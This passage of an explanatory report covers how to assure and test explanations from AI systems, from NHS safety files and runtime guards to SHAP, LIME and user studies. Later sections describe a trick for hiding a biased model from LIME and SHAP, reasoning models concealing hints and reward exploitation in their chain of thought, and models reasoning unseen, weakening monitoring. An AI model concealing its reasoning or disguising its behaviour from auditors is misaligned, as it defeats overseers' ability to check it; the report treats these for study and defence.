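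| The setting is right | Simulated shifts with interruptions | All the shifts were in daytime |
| The audience is right | Results for each group of nurses | Only two agency nurses took part |

The last column is the pattern's main benefit. A hospital with an impressive faithfulness result might not notice that it knows almost nothing about agency nurses at night until it has to fill in that row. But the hospital can't use the pattern to decide whether 95% is high enough, and a developer could fill every row with weak evidence.

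Somebody should therefore try to refute the assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, want an assurance case to survive such attempts. A sceptic might say that the nurses reversed wrong orders because the patients were obviously ill, and would have done so without seeing any reasons. The hospital could answer only if it had also tested nurses who saw the list without the reasons.

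Even a good case can go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. If the ward tool used such a model to put its reasons into words, an update could make the explanations less faithful without changing the ranking. The case should name the versions that the hospital tested, and the affected claims should be tested again for each new version.

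### A proposal for NHS safety files

Two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, already require a hazard log and a safety case, where British hospitals can record this evidence. The hazard log lists what could go wrong and what people have done about it. The standards date from 2013 and don't say what evidence of explainability an AI system should have.

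*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to existing documents at five checkpoints, so hospitals wouldn't need new paperwork.

| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which inputs matter most across all patients | Hazard log |
| Validation and verification | Whether the reasons in individual cases fit clinical expectations | Risk management file |
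| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can interpret and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | How the reasoning relates to each risk and its remedy | Safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Whether the pattern of reasons changes over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

The last checkpoint is a particularly good idea because staff could notice a change before they had enough bad outcomes to see a fall in accuracy. If a low breathing rate used to be among the ward tool's reasons for one patient in three and is now among them for one in twenty, the patients may be different, or a new type of monitor may have stopped sending the readings.

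Gigiu illustrates the proposal with a simulated warning system for sepsis. SHAP, a feature-attribution method, shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to breathing rate and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood in severe sepsis, so the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers record this as a hazard, add data and retrain the model. The weights then look more balanced, and when another method, LIME, is used to explain individual predictions, the explanations fit what doctors would expect. The developers add these results to the safety case and plan regular checks for changes.

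Clinicians also review examples on a dashboard in this story, but the study had no human participants, and Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS setting. The study therefore provides no evidence that real clinicians would understand the explanations, make better decisions with them or find the extra work manageable.

The example also relies heavily on whether the reasons look medically sensible, which is a test of plausibility. The pneumonia researchers learned most from a pattern that looked wrong. A developer who retrained a model until doctors approved of its explanations might improve the explanations without improving the model. Gigiu partly guards against this by treating explanations as supporting evidence, alongside tests of performance, bias and safety, and by recommending that developers report how stable the explanations are. But the framework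 mostly specifies which evidence goes in which document, and a hospital would still have to decide what result should stop a release.

### What an outside assessor would grade

The hospital could also ask outsiders to assess the tool. In the assurance process that Kim and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, assessors grade a project on a "maturity matrix" with four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They grade how the team worked separately from what it produced.

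Explanations of decisions come under "governance and recourse". A project is lagging if nobody can explain why the system led to a particular decision. At the next level, some outputs have explanations. At the third, most decisions do, and the explanations include information such as the system's confidence. An industry-leading project has a comprehensive explanation for every decision.

This would expose an organisation like Arkansas's care department, whose senior staff couldn't explain their own algorithm. It is less helpful for the ward, because the matrix measures whether the *organisation* can explain a decision. The hospital could get the top grade for explanations if an engineer could produce a full account the following week, even if the nurse saw only the list. The level descriptions also don't mention whether an explanation is faithful.

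Interpretability also comes up earlier, when the team chooses a model. Assessors check whether the team compared several types of model and weighed interpretability against accuracy, fairness and speed. In interviews, they can also ask why the developers didn't choose a more interpretable model. This question is optional, though Rudin would presumably require it.

In their two trials, Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance results or documents needed to grade outcomes properly. The interviews still revealed problems worth knowing about. A future user of the housing tool wanted to know how it was affecting people but had no way to find out, and an explanation of a single recommendation would not have told her. The document-tagging tool was never deployed, and one of its designers said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". Better explanations would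 not have solved that team's problem, just as they would not have solved the one MYCIN's developers had.

### What to specify when reasons can't be had

If nobody can reliably extract the reasons behind the recommendations of the only model accurate enough for the ward, the hospital shouldn't keep a requirement that the tool can't meet, and it certainly shouldn't meet it with invented reasons. It still has to control the worst credible impact in some other way.

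To make its lists traceable, the tool could record each one, the readings behind it, the software version and what the nurse did. A testable requirement would be that an engineer can rerun any list from the past year and get the same order. Bloomfield and Rushby say designers may need to treat such records as critical in their own right. They mention the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose failures were very hard to prove.

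They also describe a 2018 accident in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The records showed that in the last 5.6 seconds the car had classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, switching repeatedly between some of these. Because the classification kept changing, the car never correctly predicted where she was going. Nobody could have used this information in time to save her, but investigators learned from it what designers had to fix.

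The hospital could audit the tool every month by checking what happened to patients near the bottom of the list, and whether the tool does worse for some groups than for others. It would have to interpret the results carefully because, as with the asthma patients, good treatment of the patients at the top could make their risk look lower than it was. The patients at the bottom are more informative, because a serious deterioration among them may well mean the tool underestimated their risk.

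Designers can avoid having to trust the part of a system they don't understand by giving it a narrower job. The nurse could plan her round first and then see only the patients whom the tool would put much higher, as a reminder to look again. Duke's doctors used the calls from Sepsis Watch in much the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from transport. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the road with cars and pedestrians needs AI to recognise them, but one that runs on its own track doesn't.

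**Run-time checks.** Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting a "guard" around an AI component, which is simpler software that checks the system while it runs and intervenes if something is wrong. Engineers build the guard by conventional methods and assure it independently, so the safety of the whole system doesn't depend on understanding the AI. For example, an AI might fly a drone while ordinary navigation software keeps it inside a permitted area.

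On the ward, a guard could check the age of the readings. If more than a third were over four hours old, it would remove the list and prompt the nurse to plan the round herself. This would handle the failed monitor link without explaining the ranking. A second rule could move any patient with a dangerously low oxygen level to the top, whatever the model's score.

A guard is also easier to justify with limited testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. A three-month trial on one ward would cover about 270 uses, so a trial with no failures would give only even odds of no failures in the next three months. But if engineers are already 95% confident that the software has no faults, because they understand it and have checked it thoroughly,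 the same trial can support about ten times as many further uses. They might reach that confidence for a rule about old readings, but are unlikely to reach it for a large neural network.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards have limits. A guard that relies on the same faulty information as the AI will make the same mistake. If a monitor sent fresh but wrong readings, the ward's guard would not detect the error. If the only sign of trouble were a sentence in the nursing notes, the guard would need a language model to find it, and that model would also need assurance. Simple guards can also intervene too often. If the oxygen rule moved ten of the 24 patients to the top, the nurse would again have to choose among them herself.

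The hospital should then repeat MITRE's rating with the new controls in place. The harm would be just as severe, but if the guard on old readings worked, the likelihood of harm might fall from "low" to "very low". The risk would then fall from moderate to low, which the project leader said she could accept. That would still be her judgement, but she could now support it with tests of the guard.

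## How can testers tell whether an explanation is true to the system?

The hospital planned to check the ward tool's reasons by swapping readings between two patients and seeing whether their order reversed. Most tests of faithfulness use the same idea. If the explanation for ranking a patient first is her low oxygen level, replacing that reading with a normal one should move her down the list. If she stays where she is, the explanation is probably wrong.

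The hard part is deciding which inputs to change, what to change them to, and how large an effect to expect. People who build explanations face the same choices, because SHAP and LIME, the two best-known feature-attribution methods, also change a model's inputs and record the effect on its output.

### How SHAP divides up a score

Game theorists use a formula called the Shapley value to divide a team's earnings among its members. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), applies the formula to a model's inputs.

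Suppose the bank scores the risk of lending to an applicant with a very small model:

risk = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain postcode, and *x*₂ is 1 if he has high debts. The last term adds 0.2 if both are true. The bank also records whether he has changed jobs recently, as *x*₃, but the model doesn't use it. An applicant with all three features scores 1, and the baseline applicant, who has none of them, scores 0.

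SHAP explains the difference between the two scores in four steps:

1. Start from the baseline.
2. Switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how much each switch adds to the score.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs.
4. Average what each input added.

Three inputs can go in six orders, but the results depend only on whether the postcode comes before the debt.

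| Order | Postcode adds | Debt adds | Job change adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode before debt (three orders) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Debt before postcode (three orders) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average, which is the Shapley share | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Whichever input comes second also gets the extra 0.2 for the combination. In general, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

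where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this division meets three conditions. First, the shares add up to the difference from the baseline. Second, an absent input gets a share of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its share doesn't fall. These conditions are attractive, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

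The choice of baseline can change the explanation. If the bank compares the applicant with someone from the same postcode who has no debts, the baseline score is 0.5. The postcode's share is then 0 and the debt's share is 0.5. This correctly explains why he scored worse than his neighbour, but a bank could also choose this comparison to keep the postcode out of its explanations.

Lenders have to make this choice in practice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between a refused applicant's score and that of an approved "reference profile", and gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for refusal. The official commentary on American credit notices allows lenders to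 compare the applicant with the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed, and the two comparisons could produce different reasons.

The computation SHAP needs also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 30 inputs has about a billion combinations to try, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample. To save more work, it often treats the inputs as independent of each other, so it may run the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old who has been in the same job for 30 years.

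### How LIME fits a simpler model

LIME explains one output by building a simple model that behaves like the real one in similar cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some parts switched off at random. For a document, this means deleting words.
2. Run the real model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
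4. Fit a linear model, limited to a few inputs, to the results.
5. Show the user the weights in the linear model.

The bank's model has only eight on-off combinations. If LIME tried them all and weighted them equally, the linear model would be

−0.05 + 0.6*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂

The weights happen to match the Shapley shares, but the linear model gives this applicant 0.95 instead of 1 because it can't reproduce the extra 0.2 for the combination. If LIME counted the closest copies much more heavily, the weights would move towards 0.7 and 0.5. So the explanation depends partly on a setting that the user never sees. Lundberg and Lee worked out which setting makes LIME produce Shapley values, and SHAP's general-purpose version uses that setting.

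LIME can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it was relying on words from the posts' headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", so there was little reason to expect it to work as well on text from other sources.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe when LIME will fail. If the real model behaves in a complicated way even in very similar cases, no linear model will match it. LIME may also switch off the wrong kind of parts. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, for example, hiding patches of a photograph would never reveal this. LIME's software can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies, so a vendor who shows the weights could show this figure too.

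### Taking the reasons away

The simplest test of an explanation is to reset the inputs it cites and see how much the output changes. Resetting the applicant's postcode alone lowers his score by 0.7, resetting his debts lowers it by 0.5, and resetting the job change has no effect. An explanation that attributes the score to the job change therefore fails the test.

The table compares the actual falls in the score with the falls that three explanations predict. One uses the Shapley shares, one uses the falls from single removals, and one falsely names the job change as the only cause.

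| What the tester resets | Actual fall | Shapley shares (0.6, 0.4, 0) | Single removals (0.7, 0.5, 0) | False explanation (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Debt | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Job change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Postcode and debt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| All three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The Shapley shares and the single removals differ because of the 0.2 for the combination of postcode and debt, which disappears if either is removed. Single removals count the 0.2 twice, so their total is too high. Shapley values split it equally, so each share underestimates the effect of removing that input alone. Both explanations are faithful, but a tester who expected the Shapley shares to match the single removals would wrongly reject them.

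The false explanation is exactly right in the last row, so a tester who only checked whether the shares added up to the score would pass it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a checklist for reporting such explanations, notes that any method designed to make the shares add up will pass this check trivially.

Removal can also give the wrong answer when there is more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with either a flagged postcode or high debts, and this applicant has both. If the tester resets his postcode, the bank still refuses him because of his debts. The postcode seems not to matter, although it would have been enough by itself for the bank to refuse him.

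Testers can look for this by doing the reverse. They keep the postcode, reset everything else, and see whether the bank still refuses him. Researchers call this a test of sufficiency, and call the removal test comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = score for the full case − score without the named inputs

sufficiency = score for the full case − score with only the named inputs

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and sufficiency near zero. For the bank that refuses anyone with either problem, "because of your postcode" passes on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness. If the bank refused only people with both problems, the same explanation would fail on sufficiency and pass on comprehensiveness.

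Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can rank two explanations in opposite orders. They think this happens because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation should claim. "Because of your postcode" could mean that the bank would have accepted the applicant with a different postcode, or that the postcode was enough to refuse him. The tester has to decide which claim matters to the user and then choose a test for it. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs to hear about both his postcode and his debts if the bank refuses him for either one, since fixing only one won't help.

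Testers must also choose what to put in place of the removed input. In the pneumonia records, a heart rate of zero meant a normal reading, so a tester who tried to remove a patient's heart rate by setting it to zero would have entered a normal one instead. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods in removal tests depends heavily on the replacement. A vendor could therefore try several replacements and report the one that made its explanations look best. The hospital should settle on the replacement before it sees any results.

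### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change if somebody wrecks the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network.

Researchers took trained networks and replaced their weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, until nothing the networks had learned was left. After each step, they regenerated the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new network on them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method highlights the same areas of a CT scan even when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

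Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

Some methods fell in between. In the map that one method, integrated gradients, produced from a photograph of a bird, people could still make out the bird after testers had randomized several of the network's layers. But the map no longer showed which parts of the photograph counted for the network's answer and which counted against it. A doctor might find such a map convincing because it highlights the object she would have looked at herself.

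*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the scrambling test depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. This makes sense because, in a picture of a single bird, a true explanation and an outline of the bird can look much the same.

Passing the test also proves little. A method that listed the inputs in reverse order of importance would pass, since its list would change whenever the model did. The test is an easy way to reject bad methods, but a method that passes still needs a removal test.

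### Stability and agreement

Testers can also check whether similar cases with the same result get similar explanations. If two applicants differ by £1 of income and get the same score, they should get much the same reasons. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) summarises work by Ghorbani and colleagues, who found that tiny changes to an input could greatly alter some explanations while the model's prediction stayed the same.

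LIME can give different explanations even for the same applicant, because it chooses the altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several such sources of uncertainty. Testers can easily check for this by running LIME ten times on the same case. If the main reason keeps changing, the officer shouldn't rely on any of the ten answers.

However, a stable explanation may be insensitive. The bank's original screen, which always showed a respectable reason such as debt, might have been very stable. Some explanations also ought to change suddenly. If the bank has a rule for people under 25, two applicants born a day apart may have different scores for different reasons.

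Comparing several attribution methods isn't conclusive either. Two methods can disagree and both be right because they answer different questions, as the Shapley shares and the single removals did. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on artificial data and on public datasets about income and credit, and found that none was best in all conditions. It recommends that software show users which method it used and how accurate that method has been, instead of relying on the customary one.

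### Hiding a biased model

Slack and colleagues found that a dishonest bank could make LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking explanations for a blatantly discriminatory model.

Their trick exploits the odd cases that both methods create. They trained a detector to distinguish real people's records from altered copies. The disguised model then works as follows:

- If the record looks real, use the biased model, which decides only by race or gender.
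- If the record looks altered, use a harmless model, which decides by something irrelevant.

The system makes biased decisions about real people, but LIME and SHAP base their explanations mostly on the harmless model's answers. The table shows the share of test cases in which the disguise made the explanation rank the harmless input first, ahead of race or gender.

| Data | What the biased model used | LIME | SHAP |
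|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records of American defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in American communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The disguise designed for LIME didn't change any decisions about the real cases in the test. The one designed for SHAP matched the biased model's decisions in only 75% to 91% of cases.

An outside assessor might catch this. A disguise built for LIME didn't work against SHAP, so using both methods would help, though a more determined bank could presumably prepare for both. Test cases that look real would be better, because the disguise depends on recognising altered records and failed when the detector was poor. Testers could also ignore the explanations and compare the bank's decisions about real men and women, which would expose a model that decides only by gender. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to defend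 the two methods against the attack.

Few organisations are likely to go to this much trouble to deceive. But in the experiment, standard software failed to detect even an extreme bias, so an assessor who finds nothing suspicious in SHAP's output cannot rule out bias.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

A language model can generate an explanation of its recommendation in plain English, which is much easier to read than a list of weights. But like other generated explanations, it can sound plausible without reflecting how the system reached the recommendation.

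Testers usually can't remove a "feature" from a conversation, so they change the wording. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a common test:

1. Get the model's answer to a question.
2. Insert a random adjective before a noun in the question, and get the answer again.
3. If the answer changes, look for the inserted word in the new explanation.

If the word changed the answer but doesn't appear in the explanation, the explanation has left out something that mattered. If the answer stays the same, the test provides no information. The test is also easy to pass by accident, because an explanation that repeats the whole question will include the word.

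Another test checks the model's own account of what would change its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer, and then checked whether the edit worked. If the model's explanation is that lower debts would have led to approval, the loan officer can enter lower debts and see whether the recommendation changes. The check is easy, and she doesn't need to know anything about AI to do it.

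### What the hint tests found

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This seems more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use the written steps to reach its answer. Researchers have tested it by planting hints:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion.
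3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the main results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Anthropic also tested models that had learned in training to exploit such hints for reward, and they disclosed this in their reasoning in less than 2% of cases.

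Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones.

How often the reasoning acknowledged the hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79% when the hint supposedly came from a stolen answer key, 54% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 36% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. If a doctor types in a senior colleague's view along with the patient's symptoms, the model may adopt that view and give only medical reasons for it.

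These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were more obvious, his definition of acknowledgment was broader, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. The scores also depend on how another language model judged whether each hint had been acknowledged. When Young used a different judging procedure on the same cases, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, and one model's rate rose from 68% to 99%. A requirement that sets a pass mark for such a test therefore needs to specify the hints and the judge.

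Most users don't read the chain of thought. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint, and found a large difference between the two, though this measure is cruder.

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Final answer mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 0% |
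| Average of all 12 | 88% | 29% |

A developer who tested only GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning would get a good result, even though its users would never learn about the hint. The test should cover the text that users will see.

Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have found similar problems without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that some models gave contradictory answers to reworded questions and defended both with plausible-looking arguments. Models that write long reasoning were more faithful, but not entirely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list in all 30 attempts. When the researchers moved it from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it only 4 times, so its position mattered more than its fame.

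Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people notice misbehaviour even if it doesn't fully match the model's computation. The officer learns something important if the reasoning mentions a postcode, but if it doesn't, she can't assume that the postcode had no effect.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

A chain of thought is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or putting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need what it wrote. Young reports that in earlier experiments of this kind, how much Claude models relied on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks.

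Newer models need the written steps less. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing any working, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. They are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. The institute didn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

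In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI reports that models that have become better at predicting text in the first stage of training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some design changes have the same effect, and later stages of training can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI describes its measures as imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and argues that all the leading companies should publish such measurements.

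Most of this research is about catching AI systems that misbehave, but it also matters to the loan officer. Deciding whether to recommend a loan may take much less reasoning than a hard mathematics problem. A model that can solve the mathematics problem without writing out its steps could easily reach a decision to refuse the loan before it writes anything, and then write a sensible argument for that decision.

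### What sources and records can verify

Even if the officer can't rely on the model's account of its reasoning, she can check some of what it writes. Suppose the model recommends refusal and cites section 4 of the bank's lending policy, which sets a limit on debt. She can check whether the debt in the applicant's file exceeds that limit. If it does, that shows only that the recommendation is justifiable, as with a cited medical guideline.

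The system's records can sometimes show that a stated reason is false. Suppose an explanation cites a limit in section 4 of a policy. If the log lists every document the model received and section 4 isn't among them, the model can't have read the limit there on this occasion. It might have learned the limit during training or made it up. But finding section 4 in the log wouldn't prove that the stated reason is true, because a model can receive a document and cite it without being influenced by it.

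To find out whether section 4 mattered, an engineer has to rerun the case without it. The engineer could also rerun the original case with only the postcode changed. This is another form of the removal test, and it has the same weakness when there are several sufficient reasons. Rerunning a case requires a complete record of the model's version, settings, instructions and documents. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the engineer should run each version of the case many times, as the researchers did with *Phineas and Ferb*.

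The chain of thought may not be available for the record. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what AI companies offered their business customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic could provide the full text or a summary written by a model, but for some models it left the reasoning out by default. A summary could also omit a mention of the postcode. A bank that promises its auditors the model's reasoning should first find out whether it will get the full text, a summary or nothing.

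### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for reasons in a model's internal activity. They can break this activity into "features", some of which correspond to concepts people recognise, then strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the output changes. This is called steering. If strengthening a feature related to poor neighbourhoods makes the model recommend refusal more often, that is evidence about what causes its recommendations, and it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its reasons.

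Steering every feature for every applicant would take too long, so researchers want to estimate which ones matter. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP could do this for 116 features. It compared SHAP's estimates with the actual effects of steering, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. SHAP scored between 0.26 and 0.28 on how much a feature mattered. Its estimates of whether a feature pushed the output up or down were not reliably better than chance. The weights of a simple linear model did better on direction, scoring 0.41.

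Often the user most needs to know whether a factor raises or lowers the score. The asthma pattern, for instance, looked dangerous only because asthma *lowered* the risk score. An auditor could use SHAP on a model's internal features and might get some idea of which concepts to investigate, but would then have to steer those features to learn what they do.

Developers could instead build language models whose explanations are easier to trust, much as Rudin recommends for simpler models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions. The explanation must predict, to within a stated margin, what will happen when someone changes the model's internal state. The model must also have been trained with such changes, so that the test doesn't put it into a state where its behaviour is meaningless. These conditions address two of the main problems with removal tests by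 specifying both the claim and the permitted changes. But the guarantee covers only those changes, and the developer has to plan for it before training.

Testers can steer a model only if they have access to its internals, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The bank can rerun cases with one fact changed, and it can choose a supplier that gives independent researchers access to the internals so they can run the tests that require it.

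## Do explanations help users make better decisions?

An explanation can faithfully give the system's reasons for a recommendation and still not change the loan officer's decision. To find out whether it helps her, testers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it.

### How to run the test

The basic experiment gives the same cases to three groups. One group works alone, another sees the system's recommendations, and a third sees the recommendations with the reasons. Comparing the decisions of the last two groups shows what the reasons add. Comparing them with the decisions of the group working alone shows whether the system helps at all.

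The testers know the right answer to every case, and they include some wrong recommendations on purpose. They measure how often users accept wrong recommendations (over-reliance) and reject right ones (under-reliance), how accurate the final decisions are, and how long each decision takes.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether explanations help if the system is much better than its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies with this problem. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%. Any explanation that persuaded those people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if the explanation was nonsense. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

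Over-reliance has a different weakness as a measure. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates it with two identical loan applications. The system makes the same recommendation for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. An officer who accepts both recommendations is counted as relying on the system rightly once and wrongly once, although she could not have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge her strategy, meaning whether she follows the system when it is more likely than she is to be right. That is fairer to her, but it requires a good estimate of how likely she and the system each are to be right. Measuring over-reliance still works for comparing groups, because bad luck should affect them all about equally.

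### Real users or stand-ins?

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. The table applies them to the hospital's ward tool.

| Level | Who takes part | Example for the ward tool |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task, or something close to it | Nurses decide whom to see first in a simulated shift |
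| Human-grounded | Any people, doing a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict which of two invented patients the tool will rank higher |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program counts the reasons or scores their faithfulness |

Tests without people are cheap, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think such tests are most suitable once experiments with people have shown that the kind of explanation being tested works. A high faithfulness score therefore can't replace a trial with nurses. Simplified tasks can also mislead. Bansal and colleagues warn that people who get better at guessing a system's output don't necessarily make better decisions with it.

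### Why ratings are not enough

It is much easier to ask users whether they like an explanation, as the Stanford group did when it surveyed doctors in 1980, than to test whether it improves their decisions. But people can be very satisfied with an explanation of a wrong answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate how well a language model's response justified its answer. On a seven-point scale, responses with explanations averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. A developer could not tell from these ratings that half of the answers were wrong.

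Ratings of trust have the same problem. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice and use its explanations. Those who consulted the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A design that raises trust might therefore discourage the checking that would catch a mistake.

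### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was 84% accurate on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions, close to how well people had done alone in pilot tests. Participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, so they could not win it by copying the AI.

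After screening, each condition had about 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest saw both plus an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate. With the AI's answer and confidence score, they reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. With the simplest kind of explanation added, they reached 88%. None of the explanations produced a significant improvement over the confidence score on any of the three tasks.

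The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people did slightly better with explanations when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that people had learned to be careful.

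The researchers also tried showing the argument for the second most likely answer, either always or only when the AI was unsure. This gave people a reason to doubt the AI but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. Highlighting phrases in the reviews that a person had picked, instead of the AI's choices, didn't significantly improve it either, so poor explanations can't easily account for the result. Yet on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the person's choices said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

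This is strong evidence that such explanations add little to a good confidence score. But every group that saw the AI's answer also saw a confidence score, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help users who have no confidence score.

### Clinicians and a biased model

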